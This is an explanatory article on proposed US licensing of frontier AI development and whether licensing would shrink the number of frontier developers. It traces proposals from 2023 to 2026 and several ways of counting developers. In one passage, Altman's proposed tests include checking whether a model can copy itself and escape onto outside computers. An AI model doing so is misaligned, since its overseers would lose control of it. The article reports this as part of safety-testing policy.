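# Licensing frontier AI development and its effect on the number of developers

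## Frontier developers, licenses and the dispute over numbers

A frontier AI license is government permission that a company would need to lawfully develop or release one of the most capable AI models. AI executives, academics and two US senators proposed such a license in 2023. People have argued since then about whether a license available to anyone who meets the standards would reduce the number of companies building these models, or leave the same companies building them at a higher cost. Opponents expect it to protect the leading companies from competition. Supporters reply that it would keep out only companies that fail to meet the safety standard.

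A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the threshold therefore changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. By August 2025, OpenAI was giving away a small model, gpt-oss-20b, that scored over ten points higher than the original GPT-4 on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, not one that pays for access to another company's model and builds a product on it, such as a legal assistant.

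### What training involves

A language model is a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first and longest stage of training, computers feed the network text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming, where a computer can check the result. After testing, the developer either keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, or publishes them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter.

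The usual measure of scale is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that Grok-3, a 2025 model from xAI, took about twenty times as many.

A single training run can cost less than outsiders assume. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the cost of training his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 at a few tens of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs much more, because a company also pays for experiments, failed runs, the next model and the computers that serve its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Costs like these led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to tell the Senate in 2023 that few companies would reach the frontier.

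### What makes a rule a license

A license here means government permission that is legally required to develop or release a model, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. Several milder rules are often called licensing too. Registration requires a company to tell the government about itself or a model, but not to wait for an answer. Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or hand over information, such as its test results. Pre-release testing gives outside experts access to a model before the public has it, and becomes licensing only if an official can stop the release because of a bad or missing result.

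Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the broader term "approval regulation" for a scheme of licensing and certification that clears a product before it reaches the market. They identify three points at which the government could hold a model back: before training, before the developer publishes the weights, and before it sells access. They draw parallels with aircraft, drugs and nuclear power. A nuclear operator, for example, needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to run it. Refusal before training does a developer less financial harm than refusal before release, because the company has not yet spent most of its money.

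Licenses also differ in how the government decides who gets one. Under a fixed cap, the government sets the number of licenses in advance, as many cities have done with taxis, and rejects any further applicants, however well qualified. Under a standards-based system, every applicant that meets stated conditions gets a license, as with driving licenses, with no limit on the number. Under discretionary approval, officials decide case by case without being bound by published conditions.

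A government's name for its scheme does not determine which kind it is. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has since run a licensing system without calling it one.

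A fixed cap limits the number of developers by definition. A standards-based license sets no such limit, so it reduces the number only if the licensing requirement keeps some company from training a frontier model it would otherwise have trained. This could happen because of the expense, the wait, a condition the company cannot meet, or officials who exercise more discretion than the law appears to give them. The dispute is over how many such companies there are, if any.

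### Why the number matters

Some people would welcome, or at least not mind, having fewer developers, because they expect less racing and easier supervision. A company that expects a rival to release a stronger model next month has a reason to cut its own safety testing short. It could promise to wait, but that would put it at a disadvantage unless every close rival did the same. Agreement gets harder as the group grows, because three companies form three pairs that must trust each other, while eight form twenty-eight. Supervision also gets harder, because few people have the skill to inspect a frontier model, and each additional developer gives them another set of weights to protect from theft and another management team whose judgment they have to check.

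Others want more developers in order to spread power and increase competition. If frontier models become as valuable as many expect, the few companies that own them will have great influence over their customers and over governments. Customers also need an alternative supplier in order to bargain. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which independently tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at about an eighth of the cost per task.

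### Counting by distance from the best model

The most direct way to count frontier developers is to measure how far each company's best public model lags behind the leader. Epoch AI combines scores from many standard tests into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company seven points behind is about where the leader was six months earlier. The same conversion gives these lags for Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026.

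| Developer | Country | Best public model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
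| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 10.6 |

Two developers were within three months of the leader, eight within seven months and ten within a year. Counting from the day any model first reached each score to September 1 instead gives the same totals of eight and ten. The decimals are less reliable than the totals. Epoch's 90% interval runs from about 159 to 166 for Claude Fable 5 and from about 155 to 160 for Kimi K3, so even the gap between first and third place is uncertain.

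Very few developers meet a strict enough standard. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the top score on Epoch AI's scale since GPT-4. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese developers have trailed the American lead by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A standard that counted only developers within three months of the lead would therefore have excluded all of them for the whole period. Several of the developers behind the lead publish their weights, and the gap for open-weight models is shorter. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them have been about four months behind the closed models on average since January 2026.

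The count also changes quickly. After September, OpenAI took the lead on Epoch's scale with GPT-6 Astra at 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, 2026). On October 27, Artificial Analysis' index, which uses different tests and a different scale, had Anthropic at 58, OpenAI at 57, Google at 50 and Moonshot at 46. Three weeks later, a new Google model scored 60, above October's top score, but Anthropic and OpenAI had moved ahead again by then (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A count of only the closest rivals would have included two companies in October and three in November.

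Amazon's arrival was more abrupt. Its one model in Epoch's September table dates from 2024 and scored 124, nearly three years behind the leader at the current rate of progress. On December 1, Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a third scale, also from Artificial Analysis, to find when a closed model had first reached the same score, and put Ergo 177 days behind on December 3. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the same date, up from 64 when its weights were released on November 4. A company's lag grows by a day for each day it releases nothing, so any count based on these lags needs a date.

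### Counting by computing power

Another way to identify frontier developers is by how much computing power they have used to train a model. Epoch AI identified 33 models whose training probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from twelve developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list stops in mid-2025, and Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reached the threshold, so twelve is a minimum for late 2026.

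Only five of these twelve are also among the eight developers within seven months of the lead. Nvidia and Mistral are on the computing list, but their best models in Epoch's September table were more than sixteen months behind. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the computing list, but all three were close to the lead a year later. Part of the mismatch comes from the list's age. The rest arises because the list measures computing power, and companies differ a good deal in what they achieve with it.

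The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Only two developers on the list, xAI and Anthropic, have a model estimated above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the lower threshold, and Epoch marks the Anthropic figure as speculative. Epoch gives no figure for some large models, including several from OpenAI and Google. Inflection, Huawei and Aramco barely reach the lower threshold, with estimates of 1.0 or 1.1 × 10²⁵. Epoch had to infer computing power from test scores for some models, and when it checked that method, the average error was a factor of 2.2.

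A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computers get cheaper, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to handle a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. A relative threshold avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, for example, defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. That definition suits a historical database, but there will be a top ten whether the industry has a dozen companies or a hundred, so licensing could halve the number of companies without changing the list much.

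### Counting by law

The remaining way is to count the companies that a law covers. As of December 2026, federal licensing in the United States covers none, because Congress has not passed a licensing statute. Counting the companies whose releases the government has held back gives at least two, Anthropic and OpenAI. If Congress adopted the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold that the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models that pose systemic risk, the law would cover the twelve developers above and probably others, to the extent that American law applies to them. Legal thresholds can also be based on revenue or on what a model can do, which would give different totals.

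A legal count of developers is the right one for working out who has to file the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of whether licensing shrinks the field, because a legislature can change the count by changing the legal definition, without any company entering or leaving.

### The count used from here on

From here on, "the number of frontier developers" means the number of companies whose best public model is no more than seven months behind the leader. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it falls in a gap in the September scores, between Meta at 6.3 months and Z.ai at 9.0. A six-month cutoff would have separated xAI from DeepSeek, whose scores differ by only one point. By this definition there were eight frontier developers in September 2026, five American and three Chinese. Amazon brings the count to nine in December, if one accepts a lag measured on a different scale. The December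 count still uses September scores for Alibaba, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and one or two of these companies may since have fallen more than seven months behind.

The Center for American Progress also names eight companies when it explains who develops frontier models, but it includes Nvidia and Microsoft instead of Alibaba and xAI. Sources can therefore agree on the number of developers and still disagree about which companies a license would affect.

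Licensing could distort a count of developers based on public models because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a given score in private well before they release anything. A license that delayed every company's releases equally would hardly change the gaps between them. But if it delayed one company's releases by eight months while its rivals kept releasing models, that company would drop out of the count even though it had never stopped training.

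## The 2023 calls for a federal license

On May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the company's head, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to require a license for frontier AI development. He testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a critic of language models. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Senator Dick Durbin told the witnesses he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

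### Altman's plan

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed three, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Safety standards would focus on dangerous capabilities, and a developer could deploy a model only after it passed specific tests, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit whether the model met the standards.

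The government could therefore stop a developer in two ways. A failed test would hold back one model until the developer fixed it, while losing the license would shut out the whole company. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, thought the threat of losing a license would give companies a reason to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have the power to revoke one. Neither suggested limiting the number of licenses. Altman's plan comes closest to a standards-based license, although he never said that the agency would have to approve everyone who passed.

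He was also unclear about when a company would need permission. He talked to Kennedy about tests before deployment, but he told Hawley that the important standards were those a model had to pass before training. The difference is large for a new company, which before training has no frontier model to show the agency and may have no revenue.

Altman asked for more in person than in his written statement. In the written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Because of the "or", Congress could have followed this advice by requiring only registration.

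Altman (2023) answered the senators' follow-up questions on June 22 in *Questions for the Record*. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than any already shown to be safe. Earlier he had proposed licensing or registration, not both. He suggested that license holders might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security, and pointed out that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already use licensing. He listed the burden on smaller firms among the "many open questions" without resolving it.

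Altman did not want a license for the models of 2023. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should fall, Altman suggested a threshold based on computing power or, preferably, capabilities, which would leave startups and open-source projects below it.

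OpenAI was in a good position to meet the requirements Altman described. He testified that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and he wanted to build on the standards OpenAI had used. A new company without a safety team would have had to create one to satisfy the same requirements. Altman's plan would therefore have required less new spending from OpenAI than from most companies trying to catch up with it, though this is not evidence that he wanted to burden newcomers.

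### Drug-style review and rules for uses

Marcus wanted a license too, and took drug approval as his model. A developer would have to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and scientifically qualified outsiders would judge it. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. He told Durbin, in the exchange that Hendrix transcribed, that this would probably require a cabinet-level organization.

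Marcus based the need for a review on how many people would use a system. He accepted that a company might release one to one million or ten million people without a review, but not to a hundred million. This rule would have been easier on new companies than a threshold based on computing power, because they could have trained a frontier model, sold it to a few million customers and used the income to pay for the review.

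Marcus's license was broader than Altman's in another respect. His example of a product that should need clearance was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model act on the internet with little supervision. Its makers had built it on OpenAI's technology and had not trained a frontier model of their own. A license that covered such products would have applied to thousands of companies that do not affect the number of frontier developers.

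Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under IBM's "precision regulation", the strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, such as those affecting elections, and companies would have to assess the impact of these systems and disclose how they perform. Existing regulators could do much of the enforcement. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think a new agency was the answer and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a license. Later she told Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that she could imagine a specialized agency.

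Rules of this kind would not stop anyone from training a frontier model. They could reduce the number of developers only indirectly, by making some uses so expensive that customers bought less AI. Hirono doubted they would be enough, because the same model can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud.

### The senators

Graham and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, supported a new agency as firmly as any of the witnesses. Graham argued that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission licenses the plants and governs how companies build them. Welch, who had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology by itself. He made the same comparison with reactors, which Altman called a great analogy, but nobody asked how licensing had affected the number of companies that build reactors.

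Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was more cautious. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they supervise, a danger Marcus had also raised. He wanted to let people harmed by AI sue its makers instead. By September, however, he and Blumenthal had proposed their own licensing framework.

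### What Altman expected to happen to the number of companies

Booker twice asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. The first time, Altman predicted that many people would develop models but only a relatively small number of providers would work at the leading edge. He saw "benefits and danger" in that. There would be fewer companies to watch carefully, but there had to be enough to give consumers a choice and allow for different ideas. He expected there would be enough because the technology was so valuable.

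Later in the hearing, Altman said the number of companies able to train true frontier models would be small "just because of the resources required". He had given one reason to welcome a small number and another to expect it, but he never recommended a license as a way to keep the number down. If he was right about the resources, a license would have excluded few companies that could otherwise have trained frontier models.

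Altman gave no figure, so his prediction is hard to assess. There were eight frontier developers in September 2026, fewer than most industries have but more than the handful the senators seemed to have in mind.

When Welch asked about the perils of a new agency, Altman said regulation might slow American industry so much that China or another country pulled ahead. He also said it might impose a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't", and to avoid this he proposed directing regulatory pressure at OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

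Under Altman's exemption for small companies, a startup could have grown for years without a license, but it would have needed one on reaching the threshold, at about the time it became a serious competitor to OpenAI. The exemption would have helped university researchers, developers of smaller models and companies that build products. It would have done little for the companies whose entry determines the number of frontier developers.

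When Booker asked whether such an expensive technology could ever spread opportunity widely, Altman pointed to the many new businesses building products on OpenAI's models, which are OpenAI's customers rather than its rivals. Marcus more bluntly called the prospect of a few companies shaping what people believe a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy. Blumenthal added that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger".

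### OpenAI's international authority

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed international oversight of future AI systems far more capable than AGI. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they thought these systems would eventually need an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict how widely a company deployed them. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Below the threshold, the founders wanted no licenses or audits, which they called "burdensome".

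The founders suggested two ways to coordinate the leading projects, and either could change the number of developers more than a license would. The first was for major governments to set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, which would directly reduce the number of separate developers. The second was an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. This would hold back the leaders while companies behind them continued to catch up, so it might well increase the number of companies close to the front. The founders did not discuss either effect, and they proposed no cap on the number of developers.

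In their essay, they wrote that the cost of building superintelligence "decreases each year" and that the number of actors building it was "rapidly increasing", whereas Altman had just testified to Booker that few companies would be able to afford the frontier. Both claims can be true, because matching a given level of capability gets cheaper every year while staying in the lead gets more expensive.

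### Microsoft's licenses for models and data centers

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published its own plan, *Governing AI*, on May 25. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that the company wanted licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that train and run them. No other major proposal that spring included a license for data centers.

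The plan was strictest about AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid or the water supply. Microsoft wanted such systems to run only on licensed computing infrastructure, which would have to give people a second way to intervene if the software's safety measures failed. It added that the license should not be only for giant cloud companies like itself, and that a utility, for example, could qualify by building its own infrastructure.

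In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, which he presented to the Senate in September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed the "licensing regime under an independent oversight body" that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. He also wanted to require developers of highly capable models to use licensed cloud infrastructure, whose operators would have to prove to a regulator that they had protected it against attack. In sensitive cases the operators would also have to know who was using the models, as banks must know their customers.

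A license for data centers could help or hinder new developers. A startup that rents computers from a licensed provider gets the provider's security as part of the price, which could be much cheaper than building the same protection itself. A developer with its own data centers would need to license those as well as its models. If only a few providers qualified, every other developer would depend on them for computing power, even though some of these providers also sell AI.

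Microsoft had an interest in the outcome, since it sells cloud computing and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models. Fortune noted the fear that large companies would shape a licensing system to suit themselves. Still, Smith and Microsoft described standards that any operator could try to meet, and they asked for no limit on the number of licensed models or data centers.

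### The academic proposal

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and more than twenty co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so academic and company proposals cannot be sharply separated. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives three reasons why frontier models need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and the capabilities can spread quickly when someone steals, copies or publishes a model.

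Anderljung and his co-authors recommended a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what companies were doing, and some way of making companies comply. To make them comply, the government could give a supervisor powers to enforce the standards, or it could go further and require a license to deploy a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. They thought a license could be an excessive burden for the AI systems of 2023 but might become justified if models posed severe enough risks to public safety.

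Their worry about the spread of dangerous capabilities is the closest the 2023 proposals came to a safety argument for having fewer developers, apart from Altman's remark about having fewer companies to watch. But they used it to argue for better security and for risk assessments before release, and neither they nor anyone else who proposed a license that year asked for a quota.

### Altman changes his position

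Two years later Altman opposed the central part of his own plan. On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He preferred a single, light federal framework to fifty different state ones. The risk to America's lead was also the first of the two perils he had described to Welch, but in 2023 he treated it as something to keep in mind when designing a license, not as a reason to oppose one.

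The models had also changed, in a way that one might expect to strengthen his original case. He had wanted a license for systems more capable than those already shown to be safe, and by the 2025 hearing developers had trained models, including Grok-3, on a much larger scale than GPT-4.

Altman's reversal is some evidence against the view that he asked for a license to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more strong competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so protection from them should have been worth more. But it also had more to lose from a delay, because a rival could take its customers while it waited for approval. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence of how a license would affect the number of developers, since a company can oppose a rule that hurts it even if the rule would hurt its smaller rivals more.

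Smith still defended government intervention in 2026, after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models. He told The Next Web (2026) that officials had received information about an urgent cybersecurity risk and were right to act on it. But he was troubled that the government "had only one regulatory tool", which was export controls. Legal experts pointed out that these controls are older than the sale of access to AI models over the internet. The licensing law Smith had supported in 2023 would have given officials a second tool.

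## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework and later federal bills

Four months after the hearing with Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for an AI law that began with licensing. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), as archived by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and proposals, has five sentences on licensing. The rest covers lawsuits over harm, export controls, transparency and the protection of consumers and children. The licensing section is too short to set out a full system, but it shows which choices the senators had made and which they had left open.

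### The licensing paragraph

The license would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. The senators gave an example instead of a threshold. By choosing GPT-4, they went further than Altman, who had wanted a license only for future systems. Models have since improved, so the license's scope now depends on what "sophisticated" means. If it means at least as capable as GPT-4, the license would cover small models that OpenAI gives away. If it means close to the best available, the license would cover few companies beyond the eight frontier developers and those about to join them.

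Makers of facial recognition would apply to the same agency as frontier developers and could lengthen the queue, though they do not affect the number of frontier developers. Anna Lenhart, who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, doubted that one body could know enough about everything from self-driving cars to housing. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she said in WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023).

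Under a heading about a "licensing regime", the senators wrote that companies should have to "register with an independent oversight body". Registration alone would not make a company wait for approval, but a later sentence refers to "companies seeking licenses", which suggests that approval would be required. WIRED interpreted the plan that way, as did the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to license advanced AI, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023).

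To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs. Risk management is a standing process for finding and reducing dangers. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for harmful abilities before customers can use it. Data governance covers how a company collects, documents and protects its training data. Adverse incident reporting means telling the authorities when a model has caused harm.

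All four conditions concern the company's conduct, not the quality of its model. A developer could test its model thoroughly, discover that it gives good instructions for making a pathogen, and still meet the testing condition as written. Altman had wanted models to pass specific tests. The senators' conditions appear easier for a newcomer to meet, because a company with enough money can set up four programs but might still fail a test. The actual difficulty would depend on the standard the oversight body set for the programs. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, commented that licensing AI companies would first require definitions of safety, responsibility and harm.

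These conditions also apply to the company, although it would have to register information about its models. On the simplest reading, a developer would get one license and then maintain its programs. If each model needed its own license, the developer would have to return to the agency several times a year.

The oversight body could audit applicants. The senators also asked Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside that body. The proposal would not create separate state licenses, but a state could sue a federally licensed company if it thought the company had neglected one of its own programs.

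The last sentence of the paragraph calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to prevent regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between agencies and the companies they supervise. Hawley had raised the same fear in May. Such rules also make it harder to hire qualified staff, since many of the people able to inspect a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one.

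The senators set no cap on the number of licenses, no fee, no deadline for a decision and no grounds for refusal. Without grounds for refusal, nobody can tell whether the license would have been standards-based or discretionary. If officials could consider anything beyond the four programs, a company could have had all four in place and still been refused a license.

### How one draft law filled the gaps

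The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to specify who needs a license and to let harmless systems through quickly. Six months later, its *Model Legislation* (2024) showed how, with a complete draft bill that congressional offices could copy in whole or in part, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*.

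The draft would create a new agency and sort models into tiers of concern. A model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, would start in the lowest tier and face no requirements. Above that threshold, the developer would have to register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training, because the model would now count as high-concern and need a permit. Any model at or very near the frontier would also count as high-concern regardless of its scores, so a frontier developer would always need a permit.

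A company would need four permits: one for the hardware, one to train the model, one to possess the weights and one to deploy the result. Each permit would cover a single model or set of machines, and a substantial change would require a new application. A company could apply for some permits together, but it could apply for the deployment permit only after training was over, because that permit covers the final version of the model.

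Three officials, picked at random from a pool and helped by technical evaluators, would decide each application within 60 days. They could approve it, reject it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. A new frontier model could therefore wait 60 days for review before training and another 60 before release. The draft also allows for the agency lacking the capacity to meet its deadline.

A rejected company could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the case anew, and then to the courts. Training a model despite a rejection would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

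Developers of some systems, including self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and search engines, could avoid a full review by submitting a form of less than two pages. This fast track would cover thousands of companies, but making such products does not make them frontier developers. The agency would charge application fees, though the draft does not give an amount. Research, open-source and fast-track applicants would be exempt, and small businesses would receive unspecified support.

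In an emergency, the government could also suspend permits, seize model weights or halt AI development altogether. According to thezvi, a presidential emergency could last up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, the Center's director, Green-Lowe, stressed that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

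The Center's draft included the deadline, the appeal and the means of withdrawal that the senators had left out, but it was much less definite about grounds for refusal. The agency would score applications on a range of factors and set the passing score later. One factor was the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its safety plans. A company that has never trained a frontier model has no reputation for doing it safely, and if it is short of money it would score badly on resources as well. thezvi concluded that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit, and that the provision could lead to "generally locking out newcomers". His criticism carries some weight because he supported most of the draft's aims and thought a regulator would need some freedom to judge whom to trust.

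A clause exempting existing systems would also have favored the companies already in the market. They could have kept selling their current models while waiting for permission to release the next one, whereas a newcomer would have had nothing to sell until its first frontier model was approved.

### From a license to a power to forbid

Also in April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and three colleagues published a framework for extreme AI risks. It called for developers to notify the government before training the most powerful models and to obtain a license before releasing them. The bill that followed in December replaced the license with a weaker requirement.

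The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have to run a government-designed evaluation and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The head of the office could then start a review of up to 90 days, and could prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

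Under the bill, the office "may" start a review, and developers are barred only from deploying models that the office has prohibited. A developer that has heard nothing can therefore go ahead, unless the Commerce Secretary uses a separate power to set timelines and makes everyone wait. Under a licensing system, every developer must wait for approval, so a staff shortage would delay all applicants. Under this bill, a shortage would let models through unexamined. The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, which must also supervise chip sellers and cloud providers.

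The bill limited the grounds for refusal better than the 2023 framework did. Officials could consider only the five listed kinds of risk, had to use standardized rubrics and had to explain each prohibition. A company could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each with a limit of 90 days. A company that lost both reviews and then won its appeal could wait about nine months even if everyone met their deadlines. That is longer than the seven-month lag at which a company stops counting as a frontier developer.

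The senators wrote into the bill that new requirements should "not bar new entrants", but this was a statement of intent and came with no exemption. One definition could have worked against companies that were catching up. The office would have compared a model's dangers with what a person could do without access to any model above the threshold, so a company could not have argued that its model added no danger because it only matched those already on sale. The same comparison would have applied to the leaders' next models.

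The group introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

### Tests with no pass mark

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that postponed the license they had proposed two years earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

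The bill would bar a developer from deploying a system without taking part in testing. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, but would have no power under the bill to stop the release because of them. By the definition used so far, the bill makes testing compulsory but does not create a license. Testing could still delay a release. The department could keep asking for material it considered necessary, so a company could not be certain it had complied until the requests stopped, and the bill sets no date by which testing must end.

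Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The senators were now asking for evidence before licensing, which answers CSET's complaint that nobody had defined what a license should prevent. The bill also lists a "significant erosion" of economic competition among the harms the program should study, but this refers to harm caused by AI systems, not to the program's effect on the number of companies building them.

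The bill had not come to a vote by September 2026, when its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for one (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he told Roll Call that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

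### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a law that would license the auditors instead of the developers. They took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP into three tiers:

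| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; yearly audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed organization |

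A large developer would need a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company would pay a fee but, unlike a license applicant, would not have to wait for approval. It would have 90 days to file after first qualifying as a large developer, and the penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day.

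Under the FRONTIER Act, a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending figure to move up a tier. A startup that had spent $3 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, unless a rich parent company's revenue counted toward the total. Altman's exemption for small companies would have ended once a newcomer's model was powerful enough, whereas the Act would impose the heavier duties only once the newcomer also had income to pay for them.

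The bill also provides for a shortage of auditors. Very large developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients, so development would continue if no auditor qualified. The bill calls for a yearly report on barriers to entry for auditors, but not for developers.

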